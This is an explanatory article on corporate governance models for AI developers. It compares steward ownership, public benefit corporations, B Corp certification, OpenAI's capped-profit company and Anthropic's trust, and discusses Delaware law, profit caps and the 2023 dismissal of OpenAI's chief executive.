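# Steward ownership compared with public benefit corporations, B Corp certification and capped-profit companies in the governance of AI developers

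## What steward ownership is and how it differs from the other models

Steward ownership, the public benefit corporation, B Corp certification and the capped-profit company are ways to hold a business to a mission while it raises and earns money. Ownership by a foundation or a trust is older than any of them and overlaps with steward ownership. All of them matter to AI governance because OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models, say they serve humanity first and also need very large sums from investors.

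An ordinary share gives its holder both a vote, and so a say in who sits on the board, and a claim on profits and on the price if someone buys the company. A company that sells shares to pay for growth therefore gives some control, with each round of funding, to people whose reward depends on profit or resale. Either right can lead a company away from its mission. Investors with votes can replace directors who put the mission first, and founders with a large financial claim may want to sell when they get a high offer.

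A contract signed when a company is sold may not protect its mission permanently. Ben Cohen, co-founder of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, describes such a case in an interview in *Steward Ownership* (2025), a handbook from the Purpose Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the model. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the parties set up an independent board with legal authority over the company's social mission. Cohen says this worked for about 20 years, until the Unilever managers who had made the agreement were gone and their successors overruled the board, which then sued. Cohen is a party to the dispute and was trying to buy the company back.

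### What each model changes

Fiduciary duty is directors' legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the people or purpose they serve. The law changes this duty for a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. B Corp certification sounds similar, but it is a private label rather than a legal form. The nonprofit B Lab gives it to companies that meet its standards.

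OpenAI used the capped-profit structure from 2019 to 2025. It capped investors' returns at a set multiple of their investment, and any excess went to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

Steward ownership keeps voting control of a company with stewards, who are people or bodies tied to its mission. They hold that control to serve the mission, not for a financial return, and cannot sell it for gain. Profits also serve the mission. Founders can put stewards in charge by several legal routes. Under foundation ownership, a foundation controls the business, as at Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. A purpose trust holds shares to serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. A veto share, or golden share, is a small share whose holder can block changes that would end the protected structure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust borrows from the purpose trust. Its financially disinterested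 trustees can appoint a majority of the company's directors, but the trust does not limit what investors earn.

| Model | Directors' duty | Investors' return | Who appoints directors | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Widened to a three-way balance | Unchanged | Shareholders, as before | Shareholders, by vote |
| B Corp certification | Unchanged by the label itself | Unchanged | Shareholders, as before | The company, by letting the label lapse |
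| Capped-profit company | Mission ahead of profit, through the nonprofit | Stops at a set multiple | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, subject to state oversight |
| Steward ownership with a veto share | Set by the company's articles | Capped or redeemable | Stewards | Nobody without the veto holder's consent |
| Foundation ownership | Foundation's board must follow its charter | Outside shareholders may keep full dividends | The foundation, through its votes | Very hard; charter and foundation law stand in the way |
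| Purpose trust | Trustees must serve the purpose | Depends on the shares outside the trust | Trustees, through their votes | Depends on the trust agreement |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unchanged by the trust | Unchanged | Trustees appoint a majority | Depends on the trust agreement and company charter |

A company can combine several of these models. Anthropic is a PBC that also has a trust, and any steward-owned company can apply for B Corp certification. *Beyond Ownership As Usual* (Manelli, Pek and colleagues, 2025), a discussion among 11 management and governance researchers, identifies two differences between steward ownership and benefit corporations, the broader category that includes PBCs. Benefit corporations do not separate voting rights from profit rights, and they do not stop shareholders from taking the company's value for themselves.

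### Two principles, and two readings of the second

The Purpose Foundation began work in 2015 by studying companies with unusual owners. According to its *Meet the forerunners* (2025), it found that many of them shared two principles, built a concept around these and coined the term "steward-ownership". The practice is much older than the term, and the foundation's timeline of steward-owned companies starts in 1827 with a Hamburg savings bank. The foundation's interest in the idea is partly commercial, because it belongs to a group with investment and consulting arms that serve such companies.

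The first principle of steward ownership is self-determination. Control remains with people connected to the company, who pass it on in trust and cannot sell or bequeath it. Bosch, the German engineering group, is a large firm that separates control from rights to profit. Manelli and colleagues report that a trust company run by ten stewards holds 93% of the votes and a charitable foundation holds 92% of the rights to profit. The Bosch family holds the rest of both.

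The second principle, purpose orientation, treats profit as a means to the mission. Scholars and lawyers usually speak of an asset lock, meaning that those who control the company may draw a salary but cannot take out its value for private use. Interpretations differ on whether anyone else may share in the profit. On a strict reading, nobody receives a payout that depends on profit, and the company keeps or donates everything it earns. On a looser reading, investors may take a share of profit up to some limit. The Purpose Foundation takes the looser view and defines the limit broadly, requiring only that investors' claims be limited "in terms of time, amount or influence". Novo Nordisk qualifies under "influence" because a foundation keeps control, although the company's listed shares pay ordinary dividends with no ceiling.

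Some companies use designs that fall between no payout and an unlimited one. The Dutch bank Triodos describes Sumthing, a company that funds nature restoration and has raised money in three rounds by selling non-voting shares. Half of its profit goes to these shareholders until each has received a fixed total. Other companies take out loans and repay them from a share of profit. How strictly the lock is interpreted matters a great deal for an AI developer, because a strict lock would cut it off from anyone who expects to be paid for taking risk.

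### The veto share, and what happens when a buyer calls

The veto-share model came about for companies that cannot afford to set up their own foundation. The founders rewrite the company's articles to create separate classes of shares. Stewards hold 99% of the votes and an outside foundation holds the other 1%, and neither has a right to profit. The foundation can veto any sale of the company and any change that would undermine the two principles. Investors, and founders who are owed money, can hold another class of shares with capped or redeemable claims and no vote.

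Stewards choose the company's strategy and managers, and the foundation that holds the veto has no say in those choices, even if they are bad. The foundation has to be consulted only on matters that affect the company's structure, such as amendments to the articles, distributions of profit and transfers of shares.

Sharetribe, a Finnish software company, converted to steward ownership in 2018. According to Manelli and colleagues, it split each original share into one steward share with a vote and nine founder shares with a financial claim. Every year the company uses profit to buy back investors' shares at a price agreed in advance, and it pays founders only after it has bought out the investors. In the first generation, the same people may therefore hold both votes and a financial claim, though in different shares.

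A hypothetical example shows the effect on a takeover. Investors put €1 million into a company for shares that pay out at most €3 million in total. The company earns €800,000 a year and, like Sumthing, pays them half, so they would reach their limit after seven and a half years. After three years, they have received €1.2 million and can still expect €1.8 million. A competitor then offers €50 million for the whole company.

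In an ordinary company, the shareholders would divide the money. Here the investors can claim only €1.8 million and the stewards' shares entitle them to nothing, so no one may take the remaining €48.2 million. The stewards also could not accept the offer on their own, because selling all the shares requires the foundation's consent. The Purpose Foundation describes such a sale as effectively excluded, although some veto holders might agree to one if it were the only way to save the business.

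Steward ownership does allow the competitor to buy the company's assets instead, such as its software and brand. The stewards decide whether to sell, and the veto holder checks that the price is fair. The money goes to the company, which must reinvest it or give it to charity once it has settled with its investors. The company can also merge with another steward-owned company. The stewards don't profit personally from agreeing to either deal.

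The Purpose Foundation's own account shows two weaknesses. The first is that protection depends on the veto holder, and in a cheaper variant, where an individual guardian replaces the foundation, it is not always legally binding. The second is that the model developed among small firms, often with revenue of up to about €20 million. Triodos cites the foundation's estimate that steward-owned companies have attracted over €250 million in investment altogether. A frontier AI developer can raise many times that in one funding round.

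### The record of foundation-owned companies

Evidence on large companies comes mainly from Denmark, where about 1,400 foundations own businesses and foundation-owned companies make up roughly 60% of the stock market's value. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his co-authors have spent years comparing these companies with conventionally owned ones. In his contribution to Manelli and colleagues, Thomsen reports that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others, survive longer, borrow less, change chief executives less often and invest more in research.

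The Purpose Foundation's digest of the same literature also reports that ownership is four times as stable as in other companies, and that turnover among managers is 40% lower than in companies with dispersed shareholders. Profits fluctuate less and wages are slightly higher, but sales grow more slowly. The difference in survival is based on Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of companies that survive to each age and account for those that had not yet failed when the study ended.

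That method cannot correct for selection, because founders chose which companies to give to foundations, and they are more likely to give a business that already earns steady profits than one in trouble. Firms that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned, so their failures do not count against foundation ownership. The figure for stable ownership is also nearly true by definition, since the foundation exists to hold the company rather than sell it. The safest conclusion is that a large company can stay competitive for decades without profit-seeking controllers. It is harder to tell whether foundation ownership made these companies more durable, and their slower growth and low debt make them an odd precedent for AI developers, which want to grow fast with outside money.

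Thomsen himself lists three problems. A board that elects its own members may be hard to remove when it fails; people without a stake in profit may not try hard enough; and capital can stay stuck in a declining business because no outsider can take the business over. Danish practice partly addresses these problems. The law puts foundations under public supervision, most foundations leave daily business to a separate company with its own board, and a charitable purpose gives them a better use for spare cash than reinvesting it in the firm.

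Companies controlled by a foundation also face market pressure. According to Triodos, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground in weight-loss drugs in 2025, its foundation removed part of the company's leadership, and the new chief executive wanted the firm to "think more like Amazon".

### The German proposal and the charge of false labelling

Most countries have no legal form made for steward ownership, but Germany has come close to creating one. *Die Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (Sanders, Dauner-Lieb and colleagues, 2024) presented a draft bill by a group of law professors. The governing parties then promised a "company with locked assets" in their 2025 coalition agreement. In February 2026, the justice ministry, with the finance ministry, outlined its plan in the *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (BMJV, 2026).

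The ministries chose the strict reading. The company would have to retain its profits, and no later vote or conversion could remove this requirement. Managers could not receive performance pay. The company could take loans at ordinary interest, but not loans or other financing whose return depends on profit. Each member would generally have one vote, regardless of how much they had contributed, and would get back at most their contribution on leaving. If the company closed, any assets left after paying its debts would go to another company of the same kind or to the state. A cooperative auditing association would check compliance, and the company would receive no tax privileges.

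This goes further than the advocates asked. Their position paper, *Einführung einer eigenständigen Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“* (2025), called for profit-linked financing from non-voting investors. A start-up that adopted the ministries' version could not offer the capped shares that Sumthing sells.

Critics object to the idea of steward ownership itself. Michael Eilfort, who heads the pro-market think tank Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, called the plan a "romantic nightmare" in the press release *Etikettenschwindel, Steuervermeidung, Bürokratieaufbau, Erstarrung* (2026). In the longer *„Verantwortungseigentum“* (2026), he argues that the German name for steward ownership, which means "responsibility ownership", is false labelling because it implies that ordinary owners are less responsible, while the people it flatters carry little financial risk of their own. He also argues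 that the lock ties up capital and leaves the company free to pursue any purpose, useful or not. He repeats a finding by the legal scholar Samy Sharaf that one man, Armin Steuernagel, simultaneously held leading posts in the bodies that advise steward-owned companies, finance them and hold their veto shares.

The advocates had already replied to Sharaf in March 2024, in Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum's *Einordnung des Artikels „Governance-Washing in der GmgV“*. Sharaf had examined the articles of 39 companies and concluded that founders paid themselves too well for the asset lock to have much effect in their own generation. The advocates replied that the lock allows founders who went without salary to recover what they gave up, even in seven figures, provided that the sum is capped, reflects work done and does not depend on holding votes. They said the overlapping posts dated from the early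 years and some had ended. They were also open to a less misleading name, such as "trustee ownership".

They are more convincing about pay, because a ceiling on founders' claims does differ from an open-ended right to sell. Eilfort's point about purpose is harder to rebut. The ministries have only raised the possibility of requiring a sustainable or public-minded aim, and Triodos, which favours the model, concedes that it can serve any mission, including the watchmaker Rolex's. Anyone who relies on steward ownership to protect the public therefore has to check how the founders worded the mission.

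Demand for the new form is also disputed. Advocates cite a 2021 survey in which 72% of family entrepreneurs favoured it and 42% could imagine it for their own firm. Yet DIHK (2026), the association of German chambers of commerce, reports that only two of its 79 chambers, along with some companies, see a need for it. In July 2026, Green members of parliament filed a motion, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026), urging the government to introduce the new form quickly, but it was still only a plan in November.

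### How the idea reached AI

Steward ownership has a small part in the debate over AI developers. Advocates and a few scholars brought it in, mostly after November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed and then reinstated the company's chief executive. The Purpose Foundation includes OpenAI in its timeline but treats it as a case that needs separate analysis. Manelli and colleagues, relying on a 2024 article, name Anthropic as an example of steward ownership. Anthropic meets only part of their own test, because trustees can choose most of its directors but nothing in the trust stops shareholders from taking the company's profits, so it has no asset lock.

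Most legal writing on these companies covers the same features under other names, such as nonprofit control, purpose trusts and special classes of stock. Colin Mayer, an Oxford scholar of corporate governance whom the Purpose Foundation interviewed for its handbook, regards steward ownership as essentially a form of dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes than others. Google's parent, Alphabet, has such shares, but its founders also kept their claim on profits and may sell their shares at the market price.

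## Legal duties and outside certification in public benefit corporations and B Corps

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). This form changes the directors' duty but not the investors' rights, so how well it protects the companies' missions depends on what Delaware law requires of directors and who can sue if they fail to meet those requirements.

### What the Delaware statute requires

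The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a company to name in its charter at least one specific public benefit that it will promote. The benefit can be almost anything that has a positive effect, or reduces a negative one, on people or interests other than the shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, the company's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

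Directors must then balance the three considerations, but the statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. The report covers the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives. The law does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it, although the charter may require both.

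Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company affects or is meant to benefit. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less than 2%. Plaintiffs would need shares worth $20 billion in a private AI company valued at $1 trillion, but once the company lists, a pension fund or a group of small investors could meet the threshold. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

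The statute provides no special remedy, so a court would use its general powers, for example to order the directors to reverse a decision. Directors are unlikely to have to pay damages, because a Delaware company can excuse them from paying for breaches other than bad faith or disloyalty. A failure to balance counts as neither unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

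Shareholders can end PBC status through an ordinary charter amendment. The board proposes it, and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, and on dissenting shareholders' right to have a court value their shares. Delaware removed those protections in 2020, which made it easier to leave.

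### Two decisions about a model release

Suppose a listed AI developer, a Delaware PBC, has a model ready that would earn $3 billion in its first six months. The safety team finds that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, so the directors delay its release for six months while engineers work on the problem. A hedge fund with a large stake sues over the lost income. The fund would almost certainly lose if the directors showed that they had studied the evidence, had nothing personal to gain from the delay and had weighed its cost against the danger.

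Suppose the safety team at an AI developer that is a public benefit corporation advises against releasing its next model, while a rival is about to launch a stronger one. The directors listen to the team, decide that the revenue and the benefits to users outweigh the risk, and release the model. People it then harms may have claims under other laws, but they cannot enforce the directors' balancing duty. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could try, but would have to prove that the board was uninformed, conflicted or irrational, and the minutes of the meeting would be evidence against that. Even if the shareholder won, the court's order might come after the harm, and the directors would probably pay nothing.

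The same lenient test protects a PBC's directors whether or not they put safety first, so they are allowed to do so but seldom required to. This permission adds less than it may seem, because courts also give directors of ordinary companies wide discretion, and a board can usually defend a delay for safety as good for the company's reputation and long-term value.

Public benefit corporation status matters more when directors cannot justify their choice as profitable. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives an example in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public interest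 against the price.

### The case for the form and the case against it

Supporters value the freedom the form gives directors. According to an article on AI start-ups from the European Corporate Governance Institute, the main purpose of such legal forms is to protect directors committed to safety from lawsuits by profit-driven shareholders.

Marjorie Kelly, whose writing on corporate ownership helped inspire the B Corp movement, argues in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?* (Kelly, 2025) that a PBC can still pay investors well but no longer has to pay them as much as possible. She describes this as the difference between "profit-making" and "profit-maximizing". She expects the public benefit commitment to push OpenAI to address its water and energy use. The statute gives little support for that expectation, since a board may consider water use and decide that other things matter more. Kelly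 calls the PBC a beginning and wants to combine it with voting control by people tied to the mission.

Critics mainly complain that the company assesses its own performance. Andrew Kassoy, who co-founded B Lab and helped write the benefit corporation laws, objected that Delaware requires only a report every two years, using measures the company chooses. This is a much weaker requirement, in his view, than the audited accounts most large companies produce every year. Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* reports his view alongside those of other specialists.

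Anthropic went further than the law requires by publishing its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), but the report uses five goals that the company set for itself. One is that people solve the technical problems of AI safety. Another, that AI expands prosperity, is so broad that growth in Anthropic's sales could count as progress. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

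Specialists disagree about whether the law also shields executives. Melanie Rieback, who helps found businesses that don't pay out profits, told Pioneers Post that Delaware's 2020 amendments protect chief executives from investors who want to hold them to their social promises. Luke Fletcher, a lawyer at Bates Wells, replied that the amendments only make clear that directors of a PBC run no greater legal risk than other directors. The text supports Fletcher, because its test is close to the one courts apply to ordinary business decisions. It also supports part of Rieback's complaint, since the extra duty adds almost no liability.

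Becoming a public benefit corporation meant a weaker legal duty to the mission for OpenAI. The agreement that governed its capped-profit company put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In May 2025, while OpenAI was planning its conversion, a coalition of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Their letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), warned that control by OpenAI's nonprofit would not make up for the weaker duty. It argued that directors chosen by the nonprofit would have the same duty to balance profit against other interests as directors chosen by investors, and might conclude that this duty required them to put profit first. The nonprofit could dismiss them, but their successors would face the same facts and have the same duty.

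This argument goes a little too far, because the lenient test would rarely force a board to choose profit. The coalition is right that nothing would force the board to choose the mission either. It adds in its letter that no reported case shows a shareholder enforcing a Delaware PBC's mission in the decade since the law passed. This may be partly because some PBCs kept their promises. Still, a lawsuit requires an investor with a large stake who is willing to sacrifice some of its value, and few such investors exist.

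### OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general

A company can make its own duties stricter than the statute's. An article in Tech Policy Press urged OpenAI to use its public charter to define what it means for advanced AI to be safe and to benefit everyone. The attorneys general also wanted firmer duties. Because they supervise OpenAI's nonprofit as a charity, they were able to obtain 20 concessions in October 2025 before agreeing not to object to the conversion.

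*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the Not For Private Gain coalition, reviews the resulting memoranda. On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to write this rule into the PBC's charter. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not be a director of the PBC.

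The memoranda also require senior executives to be available to meet staff of the attorneys general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Before any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, OpenAI must give 21 days' notice and pay for the experts whom the attorneys general hire to examine the plan.

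If the developer in the example were OpenAI, its directors could not cite revenue as a reason to release the second model. The committee could stop the release. If it allowed the release for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could act against the nonprofit's directors without owning shares. The directors might still argue that the release serves the mission, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, and that argument would be hard to disprove.

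Anthropic's directors have the ordinary three-way balancing duty. No charity controls the company, so the attorneys general have no comparable power over it. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

The coalition called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but substantially better than the original plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no special say over safety. It regretted that the mission comes first only in safety and security decisions, not in other areas where profit may conflict with it, such as lobbying. An unpublished document from 2024 apparently describes some of the committee's powers. All but one of the nonprofit's directors were also directors of the PBC and had to keep their loyalties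 to the two organizations separate. The consumer group Public Citizen was harsher and denounced the restructuring as soon as OpenAI announced it, Common Dreams reported.

The overlap between the boards has since shrunk slightly. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the PBC's meetings without a vote. The company's chief executive or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, but notes that outsiders can hardly judge how it works because the companies have to disclose so little.

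The concessions may not be permanent. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. He was less worried that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the attorneys general still require the nonprofit to focus on safety.

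### What B Corp certification adds

B Corp certification adds an outside standard, which Delaware's report lacks. According to its *Certification Notice* (2024), B Lab owns the "Certified B Corporation" trademark and licenses it to companies that meet its criteria. A company completes an assessment that covers governance, workers, community, environment and customers, and B Lab verifies the answers. Companies must recertify every few years, and B Lab can raise its standards between certifications. Nine companies from seven countries became the first to meet its latest standards in June 2026, according to BusinessGreen's *First companies certified under revamped B Corp standards* (2026).

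B Corp certification gives B Lab no votes, no board seat and no say over a sale of the company. B Lab's strongest sanction is to withdraw the company's licence to use the label. Delaware law lets a PBC write a certification requirement into its charter, which would make certification a legal obligation for as long as the shareholders kept the clause. Even then, the assessment is a general review of how a company treats people and the environment, so a developer could treat its staff well, cut its emissions and still release a model against safety advice.

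No frontier AI developer appears to be a certified B Corp. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes the legal structures of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, and mentions no certification for any of them.

Kassoy thought AI needed more than benefit corporation status. In ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist*, an essay from the week after Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, he proposed that the law require every AI company to become a benefit corporation. Because shareholders may be unwilling to enforce the duty, he suggested adding a purpose trust that would vote a class of shares in the public interest. He also wanted independent bodies, not the industry, to write standards for AI companies' business models and the permitted uses of their products. He called for developers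 to disclose all their code and to build into it a rule against harming people.

The trust and the independent standards address gaps in the PBC form. The proposals about code fit AI less well. A model's behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules that programmers write, so developers can't simply write in a ban on harm. If full disclosure included the trained model, it could also make misuse easier, because others could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

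### How xAI gave up its benefit status

Some states, including Nevada, already require an outside check. A Nevada benefit corporation must have an outsider assess its impact every year and must publish a report, as The Decoder noted when Musk's company xAI became one. xAI was a Nevada company, although several accounts, including Kassoy's essay, place it in Delaware.

xAI later gave up its benefit corporation status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that the broadcaster CNBC found the change in state records. According to a fuller timeline from the Future of Life Institute, xAI started as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation in April with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment", and ended that status in May 2024. Even after that, xAI continued to describe itself in court as a Nevada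 benefit corporation, most recently in May 2025 in its litigation against OpenAI. The change became public only in August 2025. xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Nevada's rules for benefit corporations are stricter than Delaware's, but they bound xAI only for as long as its owners wanted to keep that status. They also did not ensure that the public would learn that xAI had given it up. A listed company would find it harder to drop the status quietly, because it has to put a charter amendment to its shareholders in public documents.

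### Whether legal form shows in conduct

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Maroussia Lévesque asks whether these structures affect what AI companies do. Lévesque teaches law at Queen's University in Canada and wrote the study for the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry. She compares the legal structures of three developers with their conduct. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI has gone from nonprofit to capped-profit company to PBC, and Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. If legal form mattered much, the three should act differently when their missions conflict with profit, and OpenAI's conduct might change along with its structure.

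Lévesque finds that all three companies say AI is too important to leave to commercial incentives, but end up favouring financial interests. She attributes this largely to the cost of training and running AI systems, which keeps the companies dependent on investors.

The comparison covers only three companies, which differ in age, size and business as well as in legal form. It also cannot show how Anthropic would have behaved as an ordinary corporation. Still, its result is consistent with the statute, which lets directors put the mission first but does not require them to, so the outcome depends on the people on the board and the pressures they face.

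Selling shares to the public will add to those pressures. Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study, expects the incentives to put mission before profit to weaken further as AI companies list, but she also sees new opportunities for activist shareholders and securities law claims. Gadinis told Ortutay that listing will bring out more information because investors will ask questions. Securities law may be the stronger tool in some cases. A shareholder who accuses a PBC of neglecting humanity must show that almost no sensible board would have struck the same balance, while one who accuses it of misleading investors about its safety practices can start by comparing its statements with what it did.

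## Limits on investors' returns in OpenAI's capped-profit company

Investors in a public benefit corporation can earn as much as investors in an ordinary corporation. OpenAI tried to limit investors' returns with the capped-profit company it ran from 2019 to 2025.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI says it received only about $130 million of that, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* (2023). In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing and staff.

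### How the cap worked

According to OpenAI's post announcing the subsidiary (OpenAI, 2019), the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, whose first duty was to the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on matters, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

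Investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected the multiples to fall in later rounds, as investing became less risky. By 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to Zach Stein-Perlman's *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

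Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, a podcast on OpenAI's structure, gives the example of a first-round investor who put in $10 million and could receive at most $1 billion. The investor would keep all of a $900 million share of the profits, but if the share came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the $2 billion above the cap.

The Economist also reported a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. Five such rises would lift a cap of 100 times to about 249 times (100 × 1.2⁵), so the same $10 million could return almost $2.5 billion. Ten would lift it to about 619 times. An investor whose total return was still below the cap in 2025 could reach it later only if that return grew by more than 20% a year on average. The nonprofit would therefore have received returns above the cap only if OpenAI kept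 growing very fast.

### When a cap changes incentives

OpenAI wanted the cap to ensure that most of the wealth from advanced AI would benefit everyone, and to encourage investors and employees to care about safety as well as profit. A high cap can serve the first aim without doing much for the second. Someone who invests when a company is worth $1 billion reaches a cap of 100 times only after the company's value has passed $100 billion. Until then, an extra dollar of profit is worth as much to that person as to an investor without a cap. As early as 2019, TechCrunch noted concerns that returns were "limited" in name only.

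Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, shows in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that a lower cap can have awkward effects too. In Weiss's example, two investors, Romeo and Juliette, each own half of a start-up that they expect to sell for $100 million. Only Romeo's payout is capped. The managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the sale price to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million because of its cost. On average the feature adds $5 million to the price, so Juliette can expect to gain $2.5 million and supports it, but whether it is in Romeo's interest depends on his cap.

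| Romeo's cap | His payout if the price falls to $90 million | His payout if the price rises to $120 million | Average change from the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | Loses $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | Gains $2.5 million |

With the lowest cap, Romeo gets the same amount either way, so even a slight concern for the public would make him support the feature. The highest cap makes no difference because he never comes near it. With the middle cap, he bears half of any loss but gets none of the gain, so he has a financial reason to oppose a feature that is good for both the company and the public.

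The middle cap can also favour safety, because it would make Romeo oppose a rushed release if that were the gamble instead of a safety feature. A cap close to what investors expect to earn makes them wary of financial risk in general, whether or not the public would benefit from taking it. It works best for safety when the dangerous choice is also the financially risky one, and badly when a company can earn a reliable profit now by releasing a product that will harm other people.

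### OpenAI as a steward-owned company

Capping returns and giving control to people with no right to profit looks much like the looser version of steward ownership. *Embedding checks and balances in steward ownership*, which the University of Amsterdam's Transformative Private Law Blog published in December 2023, argues that OpenAI "more or less" met both principles of steward ownership. Stewards usually hold voting shares and choose the directors, but at OpenAI the directors were the stewards and chose their own successors.

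The Purpose Foundation discussed the OpenAI case in January 2024. Its *Open Content* library lists an article that compares OpenAI's structure with the technical requirements of steward ownership and concludes that people must also put the structure into practice through stewardship. Another article in the series draws lessons from Altman's dismissal about how to design governance, financing and stewardship deliberately.

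The Amsterdam post is more critical of the financing. It reports that Microsoft had invested about $11 billion in cash and computing power, multiplies this by 100 and concludes that Microsoft could receive up to $1.1 trillion before the nonprofit got any excess. It argues that this is far too much for a company meant to be free of pressure for profit.

The figure is almost certainly wrong, because it applies the first-round cap to all of Microsoft's money. OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. Weiss cites a rumour that Microsoft's initial $1 billion had a cap of 20 times, which would allow $20 billion. If the remaining $10 billion had a single-digit cap, as Altman's remark suggests, it could return at most $90 billion. The total would be $110 billion, a tenth of the post's figure. OpenAI did not publish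 Microsoft's terms, so this is a rough estimate, but even $110 billion would give an investor a strong interest in OpenAI's profits.

Microsoft also had ways to earn money from OpenAI that did not count towards the cap. It was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, even in years when OpenAI made a loss, according to The Star's *OpenAI plans to cut Microsoft revenue share after restructuring, The Information reports* (2025). The companies later agreed to limit these payments to $38 billion in total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026), which cited The Information. Microsoft also sold OpenAI computing power and built OpenAI's models into its own products.

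Weiss considers such income one of the main weaknesses of profit caps. Deals that included corporate investors provided 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. These investors often care more about early access to technology or new customers than about the return on their shares. In a survey he cites of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. A cap on dividends has little effect on a company that invests to sell computing power.

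### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him from the board. No investor had the legal right to stop it. According to the Amsterdam post, the directors told him in an abrupt video call that Friday afternoon and gave staff and investors no clear explanation.

Almost all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Microsoft announced that he would lead a new AI team there and assured OpenAI's employees that they could have jobs too. Some investors considered writing down their stakes to zero. Five days after the dismissal, the board reinstated Altman as chief executive, though he did not immediately regain his board seat. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat,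 which it gave up in 2024.

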